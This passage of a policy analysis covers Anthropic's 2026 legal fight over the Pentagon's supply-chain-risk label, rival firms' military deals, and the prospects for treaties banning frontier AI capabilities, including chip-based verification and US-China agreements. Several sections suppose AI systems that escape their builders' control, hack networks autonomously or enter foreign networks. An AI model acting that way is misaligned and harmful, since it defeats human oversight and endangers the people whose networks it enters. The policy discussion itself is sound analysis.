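| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the first designation |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the second designation |
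| 27 August | Federal district court, San Francisco | Found the measures unlawful on most grounds and set aside the first designation |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin applied a 2010 law that defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The Department had given its reasons in a four-page memo and had since withdrawn the claim that the company kept secret access to installed models. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

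The appeals court in Washington was more cautious from the start. In April, while the United States was fighting Iran, it refused to suspend the designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with wartime military purchasing.

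The D.C. Circuit's September ruling depended on the word "manipulate" in a 2018 law. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that a company manipulates its model when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but basing their decision on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

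Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the verbs around it do, and warned that the government could now label any contractor that openly enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked. The National Law Review article extends this concern to software companies that can cut off customers who don't pay. Under the majority's reading, a developer takes a legal risk by selling the military a model with a built-in prohibition, even if the prohibition is sensible and the military knows about it.

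The courts also disagreed about why the government acted, which affects what can be learned from the dispute about AI prohibitions. Lin thought the cause was public criticism. The restrictions had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude and gave Anthropic a high security clearance, and the March email suggests that the Department might have signed a compromise after making an example of the company. If Lin was right, the military could accept the restrictions, and the label is poor evidence that prohibitions fail in the security field. The majority in Washington thought the cause was Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses", which would make the case a fairly clear example of a prohibition failing.

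Each court may be right about a different part of what happened. The Department demanded that every AI supplier drop restrictions, and it first raised this with Anthropic in private, so criticism in the press cannot explain the demand. But the criticism helps explain why the Department responded so severely, since a buyer that only dislikes a contract can let it lapse without threatening every company that trades with the supplier.

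Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel overlooked evidence of retaliation (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

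Even a complete victory for the company would not restore the two restrictions. In March, Lin said that her injunction did not require the Department to use Claude or prevent it from switching suppliers. The litigation will settle how the government may treat a company that refuses military uses, but not what the military may do with AI.

### What other companies accepted

Anthropic's main competitors had already relaxed their rules on military work. In January 2024 OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses, though it kept a ban on developing weapons. By the end of that year it was working with Anduril, an arms manufacturer, on defences against drones. In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google had promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped that promise in February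 2025. Both companies changed their rules well before Hegseth's order of January 2026, so the government didn't have to threaten them. Competition and Silicon Valley's friendlier view of defence work seem to have been enough.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion and soon published part of the contract. It lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, except to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This sounds like Anthropic's restriction but depends largely on the Pentagon's own rules, so a weapon that passed the Pentagon's internal review would probably not break the contract.

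A few days later, after public criticism, OpenAI said the contract would also rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. If the Department agreed to that wording, it was willing to accept some written limit on surveillance. A limit on intentional surveillance is weaker than what Anthropic wanted, because an agency could still collect a great deal of information about Americans while looking for someone else. In a leaked internal message, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He later apologised for the message's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

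Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an overview by Congress's research service, that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other technology companies for its classified systems. Hegseth's order suggests that these contracts contain the "any lawful use" clause. In February he had told Amodei that none of the Department's many other vendors had ever raised Anthropic's concerns.

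Some of those vendors' employees took a different view. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google staff, writing in a personal capacity, and another from former service secretaries and retired senior officers. People with military experience therefore did not all side with the Department, though those who objected to the punishment may not have favoured the restrictions.

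### Leverage and its limits

A contract restriction binds only the buyer that signs it, and the buyer can usually switch to another supplier. When Hegseth issued his ultimatum, Claude was in use across classified networks, where Anthropic had been the first developer of advanced AI to deploy its models. Replacing it took months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September the Department was still preparing to move the last classified work to other systems by October. In his November interview, Michael said the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities".

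The government was much more accommodating when it had no substitute. In April Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using it that month, while White House officials discussed working with Amodei. Lin took this as a sign that nobody seriously feared sabotage. The episode also suggests that a supplier's restrictions last longest when it sells something the buyer badly needs and can't get elsewhere.

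Anthropic had warned that the measures, if they stood in full, could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Yet the appeals court noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A company with enough civilian customers can evidently refuse the Pentagon and prosper. But the Pentagon still got AI on the terms it wanted, because it needed only one supplier to agree. A law would bind every supplier and the Pentagon itself.

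The dispute links a civilian concern to a military one more directly than anything in the Geneva talks. Anthropic used the same contract to protect people's privacy at home and to keep AI out of fully autonomous weapons, and the Department rejected both limits with the same clause. But the link came from the company's own values. Amodei's public statements of 26 February and 5 March don't mention the EU's bans or any other civilian AI law, and the United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5 for him to cite. The case therefore shows that a civilian concern can enter a security contract, but it gives very little evidence about whether civilian bans help put it there.

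### Moves in Congress

Both restrictions have supporters in Congress, but neither has become law. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed a bill that would stop the Department from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

The weapons restriction has made more progress. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defence policy bill. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force. How much the provision would change depends on what counts as authority, because a commander who sends out a drone to find and attack targets for two hours has, in a sense, authorised everything it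 hits.

The bill then stalled for reasons unrelated to AI. It left the committee by 18 votes to 9, but on 14 July a motion to begin debate in the full Senate fell short of the 60 votes it needed, with 50–46 in favour, according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*. Democrats blocked it in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. The House narrowly passed its own version the same month. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to include strong limits in the final bill.

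The elections of 3 November somewhat improved the restrictions' prospects. Democrats won both chambers, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In its *Defense Readout* (2026), Greenberg Traurig expects Democrats Adam Smith and Jack Reed to lead the two armed services committees from January 2027. Democrats will still need some Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Putting the restrictions in the defence bill would help, because Congress has passed that bill every year for more than six decades and presidents rarely veto it.

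A law might not settle the matter either. War on the Rocks reports that the administration has denied Congress's authority to limit its power in some defence matters and has refused to follow congressional direction in others. Congress could respond by withholding money, which is a stronger sanction than any Anthropic had.

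## Does the result carry over to bans on frontier AI capabilities?

The failure to agree a treaty in Geneva is fairly good evidence that bans on capabilities armed forces want, such as the ability to break into computer networks, would also fail. It is weaker evidence against bans on AI that could escape its builders' control, because such a system would endanger the country that built it. Training the most advanced models also takes large buildings full of specialised chips, which inspectors could find more easily than a change to a drone's software. But governments expect much more from these models than from any drone, and an exclusion for national security like Europe's would defeat most capability bans.

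### Why an exemption does more damage

Exempting the army from a ban on social scoring does harm roughly in proportion to how much scoring the army does. But a single system with a dangerous capability may be enough to cause the harm a ban is meant to prevent. If ninety-nine of a hundred capable laboratories obey a ban on building an AI that copies itself beyond anyone's control, the last one may still build it. An exemption for security agencies would also favour organisations with ample money and a strong motive to build such an AI. If the exemption covered their contractors, as Article 2(3) of the AI Act does, a company could keep developing the banned capability as long as it sold the result only to the government. Its engineers could later take their knowledge of how to build the system to other employers.

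Some weapons treaties contain exemptions that work. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds armies as well as civilians, but it lets each member keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for purposes such as testing protective equipment, provided the member declares this work and admits inspectors. The arrangement is tolerable partly because nerve agent can't be copied. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who steals the file can run as many copies as they have computers for. An exemption for even one copy in one laboratory would therefore be only as safe as that laboratory's security.

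### A ban on AI that can attack a whole network

Suppose governments banned any AI system that can carry out a complete network attack by itself. In such an attack, the intruder maps the network, gets in through a software flaw or a stolen password, moves from machine to machine while gaining wider permissions, and takes over the servers that control the rest. Hackers have long had software for the individual stages, but a person usually had to plan the route and decide what to do when a step failed.

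In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos had completed the whole sequence on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The test had 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could take over a well-defended company's network.

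The result also shows how hard the ban would be to draft. A system that succeeds three times in ten may or may not have the prohibited ability. If each attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰), which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. On a real network, though, the first failure might alert the defenders. Testers can also raise a model's score by using better tools or taking more time, without changing the model. A treaty would have to specify the test, and someone would have to keep updating it.

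Under exclusions like the AI Act's, an intelligence agency, its contractor or a private research laboratory could still build the system, and somebody could then steal it.

This has happened with a simpler hacking tool. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed for its own use. Within a month, other attackers had used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. EternalBlue exploited a single flaw, which Microsoft had already fixed for customers who installed the update, whereas a stolen AI model could look for new flaws after each fix.

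A ban with exemptions would also fail to protect countries from each other's agencies. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. If both countries exempted their own agencies, the ban would restrict criminals and ordinary companies but leave the competition between the two countries unchanged. A small business that fears ransomware might still welcome it. But the red-lines campaign wants to stop anyone from creating the capability, and such a ban would only limit who may have it.

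A ban without exemptions would also be hard to accept for civilian reasons. A model that finds software flaws can help a company repair them. Its ability to attack comes largely from general skill at programming and planning, so developers may be unable to remove that ability without making the model worse at ordinary work. They can train the model to refuse requests for attacks, but the ability remains, and someone with the weights can often train the refusals away. If governments banned the ability and exempted their security services, those services might become the only lawful users of the most capable general models.

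The National Security Agency reportedly adopted Mythos despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It would probably resist a ban on this capability at least as firmly as armies have resisted a ban on autonomous weapons.

### A danger to whoever builds it

Militaries would want other frontier capabilities much less. An autonomous weapon mainly threatens the enemy, but an AI that nobody could switch off would threaten its own builders, probably before anyone else. A government would therefore have a selfish reason to obey a ban on such AI, and would know that its rivals had the same reason.

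Nuclear testing offers some support for this view. By the early 1960s, atmospheric tests were spreading radioactive fallout over the countries that carried them out. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to stop testing in the air, in space and under water. They kept developing bombs through underground tests, which left most of the fallout in the rock and were harder for foreign governments to detect. The three countries gave up the kind of testing that harmed their own people and that others could easily observe.

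Biological weapons are a less encouraging case. An epidemic can spread back to the country that started it, which is one reason governments agreed in 1972 to ban the development and possession of these weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Soviet leaders apparently thought that they could manage the danger, or that the Americans were cheating too, and either belief was enough to outweigh the shared interest in preventing epidemics.

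Armies also tolerate some danger to their own side. In 2003 American Patriot batteries, operating largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen. The US Army changed how it used the Patriot but kept it in service. A defence ministry might likewise treat a disobedient AI as a fault for engineers to fix. That would be reasonable for most faults, but it would fail if the first serious one left nobody able to fix anything.

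Rival governments may both take the danger seriously and still build the system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government believes its rival will build a dangerous system anyway, which alone creates a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and that building one too would raise the chance to 15 per cent. Some leaders would accept the extra five points of risk to avoid falling behind, even though the risk would fall to nothing if both countries stopped. A shared danger may therefore not produce restraint until each side can check what the other is doing.

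The Chinese and US governments now at least talk as though the danger were real. When Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Such remarks are easy to make, and neither president has said publicly how likely he thinks a loss of control is, or what he would give up to prevent it.

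### Finding a secret training run

Inspectors would struggle to tell a lawful drone from a prohibited one because the difference can lie entirely in software. Training a frontier model is easier to detect because it takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months. A cluster of 100,000 chips uses about as much electricity as a small city, and its building, cooling equipment and power lines are visible in satellite images. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could also track the chips from the factory.

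The draft treaty on superintelligence would prohibit any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ operations, and it would require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips where inspectors can monitor it. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a thousand of them would reach the training limit in about a month, while 16 would need about five years. The cluster limit is evidently low so that nobody could reach the training limit quickly without owning a cluster that inspectors monitor.

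Checking what happens inside a building is harder. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed one way to do it. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training, a short code computed from the model's weights that can't be used to reconstruct them. The owner would keep a record of every training run. Inspectors would choose chips at random, check that their fingerprints matched a declared run, and repeat a small part of the training to see whether the record was accurate.

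Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a secret training run used a tenth of a country's chips, a sample of 50 would include at least one of those chips 99.5 per cent of the time. But the sample is only useful if the inspectors know about all the country's chips. The method also needs chips that their owners cannot tamper with, and engineers would have to design that protection and test it against the best-equipped intelligence agencies.

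Military data centres would make such a ban hard to verify. Satellite images can show where one is, but not whether its chips are training a model, running an existing one or simulating a nuclear explosion. To find out, foreign inspectors would have to enter some of a state's most secret buildings. Fingerprints reduce what inspectors would learn inside, though an intelligence agency may not believe that until it has tried to extract secrets from the fingerprints itself. A security exclusion that let the agency refuse inspection would undermine both the ban and its verification, because the government could do its prohibited training there.

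The limit would also become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that pace, after three years a training run at the limit could produce a model that would have taken more than twenty times as much computing at the start. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, which inspectors can't see from space. Further training after the main run can also add a good deal of ability, and it needs less computing than the main run.

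The United States already uses controls on chips to limit what another country can train, though its aim is to stay ahead rather than to enforce a common rule. According to Bessent, the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department also restricted remote access, in which Chinese customers rent computing from data centres abroad. Controls on chips are easy to get around because a country that owns few advanced chips can still train on rented ones. A treaty would therefore have to record who uses each cluster as well as where it is.

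These controls may also make later verification harder. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump acknowledged China will develop its own chips if the United States won't supply them. Bessent has seen few Chinese orders for the H200 and thinks China is building up its own production, although he considers it many years behind. Inspectors can learn much of what they need from a few suppliers while China depends on foreign chips, but they will also need access to Chinese factories once it no longer does.

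A ban on frontier training should therefore be easier to verify than a ban on autonomous weapons, but only while training dangerous models still requires very large computing clusters. A ban on keeping or running an already trained model would be much harder to verify than a ban on training.

### The prize for refusing

An autonomous drone may help to win a battle, but governments hope that frontier models will find flaws in enemy networks, analyse intelligence, speed up science and help design the next models. A government that gave up the most capable models might lose some of each of these benefits. Trump told reporters on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins", according to CBS News' account in the Global Times. No president has made a comparable claim for autonomous drones. SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general, so the phrase doesn't refer only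 to the systems far beyond human ability that the draft treaty would ban.

This makes refusal more likely than in Geneva. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has already written that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The United States has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. An international ban with inspectors would be hard to reconcile with this policy, even if it covered only AI systems that nobody could switch off.

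The prize may be smaller or shorter-lived than Trump assumes. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for just four years, and a lead in software could disappear faster if a rival stole the weights. A government that expects to lose the race can also be more willing to accept limits when the prize is large, because an agreement would prevent the winner from dominating it.

The early nuclear talks are a reason not to rely on that. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy but intended to keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union had no bomb and refused, partly because the plan would have left it behind. China could raise the same objection to a freeze on AI training if it trailed in chips and models. A ban might be easier to agree on if the two sides were nearly equal or if it covered only abilities that neither has yet.

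Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted by the Global Times, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its own technological advantage. The American record in late 2026 fits that description. Both governments might therefore accept rules that don't slow the AI race, such as notifying each other of accidents or using common safety tests, long before they accept a limit on capability.

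### Human control of nuclear weapons

The best example of rivals accepting restraint on military AI is still the political statement that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima in November 2024, affirming the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not need inspectors or the agreement of any third country.

The statement covers only the final decision, so both countries can still use AI in systems that detect incoming missiles, compare possible responses or advise a president who has a few minutes to choose. The person giving the order could still rely almost entirely on AI output. Neither side had to dismantle anything, since neither was known to want an AI that could launch nuclear weapons by itself.

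The danger was also shared to an unusual degree, because software that started a nuclear war by mistake would probably destroy the country that had installed it. The Lima statement therefore supports the view that rivals can reject a capability that frightens both of them, as long as they give up little by doing so and nobody has to check compliance. Rivals might both fear AI that escapes human control, but a ban on it would probably fail the other two conditions, because a reliable ban would need inspections and limits on models that governments want for other reasons.

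In late 2025, the United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution calling on states with nuclear weapons to keep nuclear command systems that use AI under human control and to affirm this in their national policies. Well over a hundred states voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against it, and China did not support it. The United States had already promised to keep a human in control of nuclear decisions, so it presumably objected less to the principle than to letting the Assembly define what the principle requires. Governments had raised much the same objection to rules on autonomous weapons.

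In Shenzhen, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States had another opportunity to address AI. In their joint text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeat that nobody can win a nuclear war and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they do not mention AI. The three governments could still raise it in that dialogue, which would matter because Russia took no part in the Lima statement.

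### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In the Chinese list of results, China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides undertake "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". The American version is much the same but uses the term "super intelligence". The agreement therefore obliges the two governments to talk but doesn't oblige either to limit a model, and its published terms don't cover what the armed forces may build.

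The incident channel could be more useful, but its value depends on details the governments haven't published. Stan notes that they haven't said what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that they haven't said what each must tell the other. In talks before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. If an American agency's AI system got out of control and entered Chinese networks, Washington would have good reason to call Beijing before Beijing took it for a deliberate attack. But Washington would also have to admit that the system existed, and an agency could well prefer to wait and hope that this wouldn't be necessary.

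Bessent described somewhat larger ambitions on 10 November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expects the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. Shared tests would be a practical step towards a capability ban, which needs an agreed way of deciding whether a model has the forbidden ability. Sharing tests of cyber capabilities would be awkward, because a detailed test of network attacks reveals something about how to carry one out.

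The presidents apparently went further in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect this understanding. If his account is right, the understanding extends the idea behind the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons, and a president who has revoked many of his predecessor's AI policies accepted it.

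The understanding's requirements are unclear. The details come from Bessent's interview, and Xi's remark about keeping AI under human control is less specific. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. They would have to decide which actions are "major" and how much a human has to do. A drone that spends two hours searching an area for armoured vehicles would probably be allowed, since a commander sent it out and a single strike is hardly a major action.

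Bessent gave the interview on 20 November, the day the Review Conference in Geneva was supposed to end. American diplomats there were resisting a mandate to negotiate binding rules while their government presented a promise of human involvement as one of the main achievements of the president's trip. The United States evidently didn't object to limits on military AI in principle, but it preferred a limit that it could interpret for itself and that it had agreed with the one rival it considers an equal.

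Modest talks sometimes come before real restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their first hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. The Cuban missile crisis had made both agreements easier to accept, though the hotline didn't cause the treaty, which the two countries had been negotiating since the 1950s. An AI accident that alarmed the American and Chinese governments might have a similar effect. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would show whether the dialogue had moved beyond procedure.

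### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

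Each company promised four layers of checks. It will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, especially in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical threats. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor will assess it independently, and a committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company deals with any problems. The government appoints no auditor and prescribes no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will develop standards among themselves.

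The part of the accord closest to a limit on capability is the companies' promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Because of the word "unintended", a model that could take over a company's entire network would comply if it did so only on instruction. An intelligence agency could buy that model without its maker breaking the promise. The accord addresses the danger that the red-lines campaign fears most, a system acting against its makers' wishes, but does not limit the ability to hack.

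The promises come from companies, so they don't apply to a model that a government agency trains for itself. Companies may also find them hard to keep for models they install on military systems, which they may be able to monitor only during training. Anthropic signed the accord four days after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. The government was apparently willing to trust the company's internal controls in general but treated a restriction the company had built into a military product as a threat.

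The White House has since added some deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have their board committees meet by the same date. These deadlines make it possible to check whether a company has at least formed a team or hired an auditor. Outsiders will find it harder to judge the quality of the audits unless the companies publish them.

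Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the administration's task force on AI, whose members attended the December meeting, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). He oversees agencies that would want some of the capabilities a ban would forbid. His position gives him access to secret evidence of how dangerous the models are, but it could also make him less willing to deny them to his own agencies.

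According to the accord, it may one day make sense to write these steps into law. Legislators could require audits of every frontier model without banning any capability, and the companies that signed the accord would find it hard to object in principle. Legislators would then have to decide whether auditors may examine models that companies build for intelligence agencies.
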